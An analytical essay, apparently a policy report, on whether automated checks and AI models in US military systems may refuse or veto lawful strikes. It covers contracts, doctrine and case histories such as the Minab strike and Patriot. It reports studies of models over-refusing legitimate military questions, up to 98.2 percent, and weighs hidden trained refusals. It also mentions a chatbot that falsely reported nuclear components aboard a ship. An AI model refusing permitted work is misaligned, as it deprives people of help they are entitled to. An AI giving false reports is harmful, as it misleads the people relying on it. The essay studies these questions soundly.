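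Blocking every target with an out-of-date record would probably have stopped the strike until somebody checked again. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 300 of those records had been flagged as out of date, the block would have sent 300 targets back to analysts on the opening day of a war, most of them probably genuine. Commanders who wanted a surprise attack would have seen that as a serious setback. But a fixed site that has been on a target list for years can usually wait a few hours for a new photograph, so each false block might have done little harm.

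A narrower check would compare each target with recent images and public maps. Commercial images from 2018 showed the school's painted walls, football pitch and playground markings, and the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. According to Torpey, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Experts quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggest automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and passing anomalies to a person. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck targets for reasons to disqualify them. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies, but gave no count of false alarms.

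People could have done the same check. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Cutting those teams and speeding up targeting probably raised the share of wrongful requests, which makes each check more valuable.

The aftermath also weakens the argument that voters can hold officials responsible for wrongful strikes. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the nearly finished investigation until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Voters can hardly punish officials for a mistake if the government withholds its official explanation until after the vote.

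### Patriot: a check that failed to recognize friends

Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and attack targets largely by itself while its crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for years, calculated that these were two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war, or 18 percent.

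Patriot already had an automated safeguard against such mistakes. Its radar sends a coded signal to an approaching aircraft, and a correct reply from the aircraft's transponder identifies it as friendly. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Patriot's software then classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. The battery had no working link to the wider air defence network, which might have corrected the error. Its crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack and fired.

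In the second case, as Paul Scharre reconstructs it in *Army of None* (2018), the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. With those settings, the system would fire unless the crew stopped it, whereas an interlock would have kept it from firing until they acted.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the identification system had performed very poorly. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, software that mistook even one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have produced more false alarms than there were missiles.

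A stricter check might have saved all three airmen. It could have withheld fire until a second radar confirmed the missile, or whenever the track stayed on routes assigned to friendly aircraft. But either rule could also have let a real missile reach a crowded base. The Tornado case also shows a weakness in the proposal to exempt self-defence from any veto. The crew that fired believed they were defending themselves, so the exemption would have covered the shot that killed two allies.

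### A machine that overrules pilots

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a program that can take control from the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths had occurred when pilots flew undamaged planes into the ground, often after blacking out or losing track of which way was up.

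The program compares the plane's position and path with a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts whether an escape manoeuvre, a roll to level wings followed by a hard pull upwards, would still clear the ground. When the escape is about to become impossible, the program flies the manoeuvre and then hands control back to the pilot. The designers gave it three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots had disliked earlier warning systems that went off during normal low flying, and the system cannot prevent crashes if pilots switch it off.

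Within about seven years of introducing the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In a 2016 case made well known by the cockpit video, a student blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona and his plane dived towards the desert. His instructor was still shouting at him to recover when the system pulled the plane up.

The example shows that armed forces will sometimes let software override a trained professional, but it is only partly comparable to a strike veto. Mountains do not move or disguise themselves. Pilots all want to avoid the ground, so the program never has to overrule their aims. If it acts by mistake, the result is usually a few seconds of unwanted climbing, whereas a false block in battle can get people killed. The Air Force also ordered and tested the program, and pilots know how it works and can override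 it.

A missile that turns away from an unexpected red cross is much like the F-16 program. Both act late, on a narrow trigger, and almost always as the commander wants. Software that judges whether a strike is proportionate has none of these advantages.

An automated check on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The program pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on both flights. Boeing had left the program out of the pilots' manuals, which made the crashes harder to prevent. A supplier that trains a model to refuse orders without telling commanders would be keeping a similar secret.

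### How often language models refuse soldiers

Language models can refuse far more than the 3 percent of lawful requests in the worked example. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald and colleagues tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2 percent of the questions outright. Models also gave evasive answers to between 0 and 21.3 percent of the questions.

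FitzGerald works for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes models for soldiers and gains if other models look unhelpful. The questions also concentrate on the subjects most likely to trigger a refusal, such as violence and terrorism, so refusal rates would be lower in ordinary staff work. The models tested were public ones and did not include government versions such as Claude Gov. Even so, the results show that refusal behavior suited to the public can make a model nearly useless to a soldier.

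The test contained only legitimate questions, so it measured how often the models refuse wrongly but not how often they would refuse to help with a wrongful strike. A model that refuses because a request mentions bombing will refuse lawful and wrongful requests about equally often. In the worked example, such a model prevents more harm than it causes only if a wrongful strike is at least 49 times as bad as a false block, and making the model more or less strict does not change that figure. To do better, a model has to respond to something that distinguishes wrongful strikes from lawful ones, and that information may not be in the prompt.

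Refusing a question also does much less harm than blocking a strike, as long as the staff are still used to working without the model.

### What people do with warnings

An override can greatly improve the balance if the officer can tell correct blocks from false ones. Suppose that in the worked example an officer reviews every block, lifts 90 percent of the false ones and upholds 80 percent of the correct ones. About three lawful strikes and 11 wrongful ones stay blocked. Leaving aside harm from delay, the check then prevents more harm than it causes even if a wrongful strike is only about a quarter as bad as a false block. But if the officer lifts nine blocks in ten without reviewing them, the ratio of false blocks to correct ones stays at 2.1, and the number of wrongful strikes prevented falls from 14 to 1.4.

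Experience in hospitals suggests a real danger that officers will learn to ignore a check that often raises false alarms. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of its drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, because many of the alerts did not matter for the patient concerned. But frequent false alarms do not always lead people to ignore real ones. Wickens and colleagues studied American air traffic controllers in 2009 and found that nearly half of their collision alerts were false, but controllers who saw more false alerts were not clearly more likely to ignore true ones. The controllers could see the planes on their screens and judge each alert for themselves.

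People can also misread correct information from a machine when they expect an attack. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had only minutes to decide and was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

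The opposite error is to trust the machine too much. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Students are not trained officers, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their software. In a more recent case that Torpey mentions, a special operations analyst's chatbot falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship, and American forces nearly boarded the ship.

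How much people rely on AI depends partly on how familiar they are with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. An officer who has taken one short training course might therefore be the most likely to accept a wrong verdict from an automated check.

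Too much trust would weaken a veto by making people careless before it acts. In the worked example, 6 of the 20 wrongful requests get past the check. If commanders left the checking to the software, wrongful requests would have to rise from 20 to about 67 before as many got through as with no check at all. A check that actually catches 70 percent can therefore offset a large increase in carelessness. At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, some users relied on Maven to catch stale records when it had no such function, so their trust reduced scrutiny without adding any protection.

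The content of a warning probably matters as much as its frequency. A hurried commander has little reason to stop at one target because its record is out of date when hundreds of others carry the same notice, but a photograph of a football pitch inside the target area is a specific reason to look again.

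## How contracts assign the power to refuse

Officers can plan around a refusal if they know about it before the operation. The purchase contract is the natural place to settle when a model may refuse, because it records what an official and a supplier agree the product will do. A contract can permit the customer to use a model for some purpose, name who controls the filters around it, or oblige the supplier to deliver a model that answers. Permission alone does not guarantee an answer. If a contract lets the Pentagon use a model for every lawful strike, the staff planning the attack on the car-bomb workshop may ask for its help, but the model may still refuse.

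### Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026

In a Department of War (2026) memorandum on making the armed forces "AI-first", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. LexBlog noted early in the year that the Pentagon had not yet released that language.

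The order targets usage policies and does not expressly forbid trained refusals. The passage that comes closest to doing so rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and calls for benchmarks of objectivity within 90 days. It is unclear whether that passage would cover a model that declines to rank targets, because the model has not given an untruthful answer.

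Other parts of the memorandum affect refusals indirectly. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves testers less time to find refusals that no official has approved. He also told programme managers to buy modular systems, in which another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. If managers do this, staff can more easily replace a model that refuses a task.

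In the same memorandum, Hegseth called moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Santoro wanted accountable leaders to settle such trade-offs before the fighting starts, and Hegseth did settle this one. But he settled it for the whole department, and a balance between speed and alignment that suits office software may be reckless in battle management.

In June President Trump backed the policy with a memorandum. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), he ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a narrower power to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy, as well as a ban on using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance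 of citizens. Under either account, a supplier that bargains for a limit risks losing its contract.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. It published excerpts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). But The Intercept (2026) reported in March that the company did not respond when asked for specific contract language. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google's wording comes from the news outlet The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the full details are classified.

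Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a defence official confirmed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to all lawful uses of its model Grok. Four days earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a source had identified xAI as the company that was "ok with" that standard at any level of classification. xAI did not respond to Axios, and the press has not reported detailed terms.

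OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its contract is weaker than the list. It lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human decision before every shot, so the contract adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions.

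OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so that later changes could not loosen the limits. The published excerpt partly supports this, because it gives the 2023 date of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so a court could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time. Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy soon, so the missing date could matter.

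eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that Google and the Pentagon agreed only that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" target selection, autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock argues that the first phrase has no legal weight, because it calls a use unwelcome without making it a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, points out that "appropriate" oversight does not have to put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

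The two companies differ most over who controls the safety settings. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the protections it runs around the model. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and runs and updates classifiers, programs that check whether anyone has crossed its red lines. Google must help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, complained in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

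OpenAI's arrangement seems to give it more technical power than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not alter Claude Gov after delivery or see how the Pentagon used it. A company that runs its own safeguards can in principle tighten them during a war, which is close to the threat Michael described when he argued for excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon may have cared more about contractual permission than about who controlled the safeguards, or it may have trusted OpenAI more.

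OpenAI also argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that has to operate without a data link, but a model in a data centre could choose targets for a drone with a working link. Keeping the model in the cloud therefore makes some uses harder, but the rest of the protection depends on the filters and the contract.

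None of the known contract terms specifies whether a model may decline a lawful request. OpenAI's "full discretion" suggests its model may, and the company says it is not supplying models without safety training. But Axios reported in mid-February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work, so the military versions presumably decline less often than the public ones. Adjusting filters, as Google has promised to do, would not by itself remove a refusal its model learned in training.

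Google's agreement reportedly "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This lets the government decide on any lawful strike but does not specify who determines whether a strike is lawful. In practice, the government's own lawyers will usually do so. Google can still decline new work. Tom's Hardware reported that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

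OpenAI's excerpts include no procedure for disputes. The company says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated the terms, as with any contract. Termination cannot undo a strike, and in wartime it could leave troops without a tool they rely on. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and researchers will also be involved and might notice a breach, but the excerpts do not give them the power to stop an operation.

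| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance | Mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are unwelcome without "appropriate" human oversight | None known beyond the law |
| Who controls the safety settings | OpenAI | Google, which must help change them on request | Unknown |
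| May the model refuse? | Probably, since OpenAI keeps discretion over its safeguards | No known ban, but the government can ask for looser filters | Unknown |
| Who decides in a dispute | No published procedure; OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach | The government, for lawful operational decisions | Unknown |
| Where the terms come from | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Press reports based on an anonymous source | A defence official and an anonymous source, in the press |

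### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit led to the release of more contract documents. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and later amendments to them.

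An expanded OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, concerned the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the contract defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The paperwork does not describe the requests that such a model should accept.

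OpenAI says it never agreed to this wording. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Both sides therefore accept that the Pentagon asked for the wording, and the only dispute is whether it reached a signed contract.

Some facts give reason to doubt the denial. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. In a separate paper, signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government agreed to the contents of an expanded version P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date.

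A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement does not rule out an earlier, superseded contract that included it, though Evans's denial covers earlier contracts too. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted all of the section's text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon disputes the wording of the released document.

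Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean, more modestly, that the model answers questions a military planner needs to ask, such as how to rank targets for drone strikes. The public version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept do that. The wording fits both readings because it sets no number and does not distinguish between lawful and criminal requests. Agreeing to help plan the shooting of prisoners would also lower a model's refusal rate.

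A better specification would have the supplier promise two test results: that the model declines no more than, say, 1 percent of a set of lawful requests written by officers, and at least 99 percent of a set of plainly criminal ones. An official who signed such a contract would have approved refusals within those limits, at least for the kinds of request in the tests. This would close much of the authorization gap for a planning aid. A model that steers a weapon would also need an override, because the 1 percent of lawful requests it may decline could include the strike on the workshop.

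### The ordinary rules on software licences

When the Pentagon buys commercial software without special terms, it usually gets the supplier's standard ones. DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026), part of the department's purchasing regulations, requires it to accept the licence offered to the public unless that licence conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. The department may not make a supplier give up rights in the software except by mutual agreement. DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* (2026) limits the government to the rights in the licence. The government must negotiate for any others and list them in the contract.

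An AI company that includes its usage policy in its public licence can therefore expect the policy to apply when the Pentagon buys its model, unless the Pentagon negotiates its removal. Hegseth's memorandum reverses that default for AI. Officials can follow both the memorandum and the regulations if they decide that a licence with limits does not meet users' needs and then negotiate or buy elsewhere. They may not force a supplier to hand over rights it has not agreed to sell.

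For software that is not commercial, the government's rights depend largely on who paid to develop it. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), which replaced the older text from 1 February, the government gets unlimited rights if it paid for all the development. If it shared the cost, it may use the software within the government without restriction. If the supplier paid for everything, the government gets narrower rights and has to negotiate for more. A government that objects to suppliers' limits could therefore pay to develop its own model, though that would be an expensive way to resolve a dispute over two clauses.

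These rules cover the right to use, copy, modify and share software, but they don't require the software to perform any particular task. A model trained to refuse a request could still refuse it from a general with an unlimited licence. The rules are also only a guide to the 2025 deals, because those were prototype agreements, which left the parties freer to write their own terms.

### A draft clause against refusals

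The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, tried to ban some refusals. Under its draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 6 March, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would also have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the supplier's commercial terms.

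But the draft also states that this ban does not require anyone to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. A supplier would probably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could have left in place a refusal the model had learned in training. The draft would therefore have had the least effect on learned refusals, which are the hardest limit for an officer to get around.

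GSA also did not define "discretionary". A refusal that the law requires is clearly not discretionary, but a refusal because the model is unreliable at a task is harder to classify. Anthropic gave unreliability as its reason for its limit on autonomous weapons. The draft did allow an agency and a supplier to jointly revise the paragraph containing the ban for a particular order. So refusals would have been forbidden unless an official agreed to one, which is close to the view that the state must order the check.

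Other parts of the draft would have done more to uncover hidden refusals. The draft would have required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one. It would also have let officials run their own tests on the working system at any time, and required the system to summarize the steps between a request and its answer. An officer who can read why a model declined is more likely to spot a mistake.

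Contractors reacted strongly, and by late March GSA had postponed the clause and extended the comment period, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one that covers only the work in each contract and the model's commercially available features. The firm's list of changes does not mention the ban on refusals. But a supplier could argue that an agency that licenses a model's commercial features also accepts the refusals that come with them.

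The revised clause assigns duties to four kinds of company: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it for a particular use, and the provider that delivers the finished product. Any of them might introduce a refusal. The Pentagon used Claude through Palantir, for instance, so an officer whose request was refused might not have known which company to ask. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the duties would reach companies that have not signed the main contract.

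The revised clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and comments were due in early August. If GSA adopts it, the clause would govern purchases through GSA but would not change the Pentagon's separate agreements with AI companies.

### What a signature can authorize

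A contract can give an algorithm's refusal some democratic authority, because an official who knowingly accepts the refusal has arguably authorized it. The contract can also name who may change the filters and which officer can lift a block, and forbid changes during an operation without that officer's consent. Both a supplier that does not want to take part in operations and a commander who depends on the model should welcome such terms.

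However, the official who signs the contract is usually a purchasing officer, not the commander who will need the model in battle. Purchasing officers do not approve strikes and may not foresee the consequences of a particular refusal. The commands that will use a model should therefore approve what it may refuse before anyone signs.

Secrecy weakens the claim that the public has consented. Armed forces may have to hide which requests a model declines, but an enemy would gain little from learning which company controls a filter or who settles a dispute. Voters know this about Google's deal only because someone talked to a reporter.

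The parties can also change the terms whenever they agree to. After critics objected that OpenAI's deal still allowed mass domestic surveillance, the company and the Pentagon changed it within days, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The new wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March, forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Public pressure improved this contract, but the parties could remove the new wording just as fast, and if they did so in a classified amendment, the public would not know to object.

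Civilians near a target are not parties to these agreements. If the Pentagon broke OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, OpenAI could complain, but the civilians would normally have no right to enforce the contract. They would depend on a company that might lose a large customer by complaining, and that could be excluded from the supply chain under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act.

Congress does not vote on the terms of each contract. Khlaaf objects that companies are gaining power over matters that are "ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails on a state's use of force. An any-lawful-use clause avoids that problem by taking the company out of the decision, but Congress did not vote on that clause either. Hegseth introduced it by memorandum, and his successor could withdraw it the same way. When the Pentagon negotiates separately with each company, the same request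 may also meet different safeguards depending on whose model the staff use. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's own terms to every company, but Google's reported agreement two months later gave the government more say over the filters. Only a rule that binds the Pentagon whichever supplier it chooses could prevent such differences.

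## How statute and military doctrine could decide who may build in a veto

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from every supplier. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected. The directive does not mention vetoes or refusals, but several of its clauses bear on who may build in a veto.

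### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known clause calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. People usually read the clause as a safeguard against machines that fire too freely, but it arguably also limits machines that block a strike. An officer who orders a strike and finds that the weapon will not carry it out has lost some of that judgment. But an officer who picks a missile knowing that it turns away from red crosses has exercised that judgment in advance. On this reading, the clause counts against hidden vetoes more than against known ones.

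Another clause directly requires a machine check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack vehicles at the car-bomb workshop, with a limit of 20 minutes and 500 metres. The cars drive off, and the drone follows them to the edge of the area. Even if the commander still wants them destroyed, the drone must break off or request operator input. The operator can override the check by extending the area, but if jamming has cut the link, the drone must break off.

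This algorithmic veto has clear authority behind it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, a presidential appointee, approved the directive, and the commander sets the limits for each attack. The supplier builds the mechanism but doesn't choose the rules. However, the check enforces the commander's intentions, so it can stop a weapon that strays from them but can't stop a bad order. It would not have saved the school at Minab if, as the preliminary finding suggested, staff had set the wrong coordinates.

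The directive's glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage, but it has no matching term for an attack that a weapon wrongly withholds. Such an attack could still count as a "failure", which the glossary defines as any inability of a system to perform as intended. The glossary adds that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon has therefore rejected the idea that withholding fire is always safe, but it has not set an acceptable number of false blocks.

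Other clauses are hard to reconcile with a secret veto that first appears during a strike. They require that relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology. They also require controls that show operators which actions the system will perform and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research in a second review before the weapon enters service. In each review, any one of the three officials can stop the weapon by withholding approval. They verify that the weapon will stop an engagement or request operator input when it cannot stay within its limits, that its design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and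 that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

This review is a natural place to authorize a model's refusals. If the supplier of a drone's steering model listed what the model would refuse to do, and the three officials approved the drone after seeing that list, the listed refusals would no longer fall into an authorization gap. The directive does not require such a list, but it does require a new review if a later version's algorithms differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. That could apply to a new model that refuses much more or much less than the old one.

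Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, a category that seems to include Patriot. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Since the fiscal 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of these waivers. The Institute for Law & AI lists this requirement among the act's notable provisions.

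The directive also excludes cyber weapons and any system that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that ranks targets for a planner, or that chatbot's refusals. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software that prioritizes targets or draws an operator's attention to them, but only as a function of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, such software would have to undergo the directive's realistic testing, where testers could find its refusals.

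### The update that Trump ordered

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December. Congress may know more than the public, because the law has required the Secretary since fiscal 2024 to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

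The memorandum requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and to follow the memorandum's own policies. One of those policies is that no company or adversary should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The wording leaves unclear whether officials may accept a supplier's block that they know about. They may if the words about approval apply to the whole list, but if those words apply only to modifications, the policy forbids suppliers from having any power to block the system.

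Both readings rule out a secret off switch. They apply less clearly to a trained refusal, because the policy concerns what a company can do, and a model can keep refusing requests after its supplier has lost control of it. Neither reading stops the military from installing its own checks. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A program is not an individual, so a check could get its authority only from a person in that chain.

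Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how Hegseth would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. An updated directive could settle who may build in a veto, but the same officials would write, apply and waive the rule.

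### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

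Lawyers in these reviews ask whether a weapon is lawful, and a missile does not become unlawful because its software sometimes blocks a strike on a lawful target. They could therefore approve a drone with a dozen hidden vetoes. A built-in check matters to them when the weapon would be unlawful without it. Suppose an autonomous drone can recognize armed men but needs a separate detector to tell whether they are surrendering. The lawyers would have to treat the detector as part of the weapon and ask how often it fails. If the armed forces later removed the detector, or added a switch to turn it off, that modification would require another review.

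A government could extend the review to every refusal without changing the treaty. Its lawyers would ask the supplier under what conditions the weapon withholds fire, and would check whether aborting an attack could itself break the law. For example, the review should establish that a missile that turns away from an ambulance will not land on a crowded street.

The reviews are a limited source of authority. Each state reviews its own weapons, Article 36 does not require it to publish the results, and only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure. Planning software may go unreviewed unless a government treats it as a means or method of warfare.

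### What Congress has enacted and proposed

The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, states as national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision is aimed at machines that might launch weapons. It does not mention vetoes and contains no penalty. Still, software that withheld the unlock codes because it judged an order unwise would fit badly with the policy, because it would keep people from carrying out the President's decision. A permissive action link also blocks a launch, but it differs from such software because a person unlocks it.

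In June 2026 several Democrats in Congress introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes proposals from Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, one from Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and one from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A law of this kind could require a check.

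The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, put most of the Coons–Reed text and much of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill into its draft of the annual defence bill. Under that draft, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. People must be able to supervise weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the weapons must record how they selected targets. The draft would turn the directive's review process into law. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit using autonomous technology to track or profile individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

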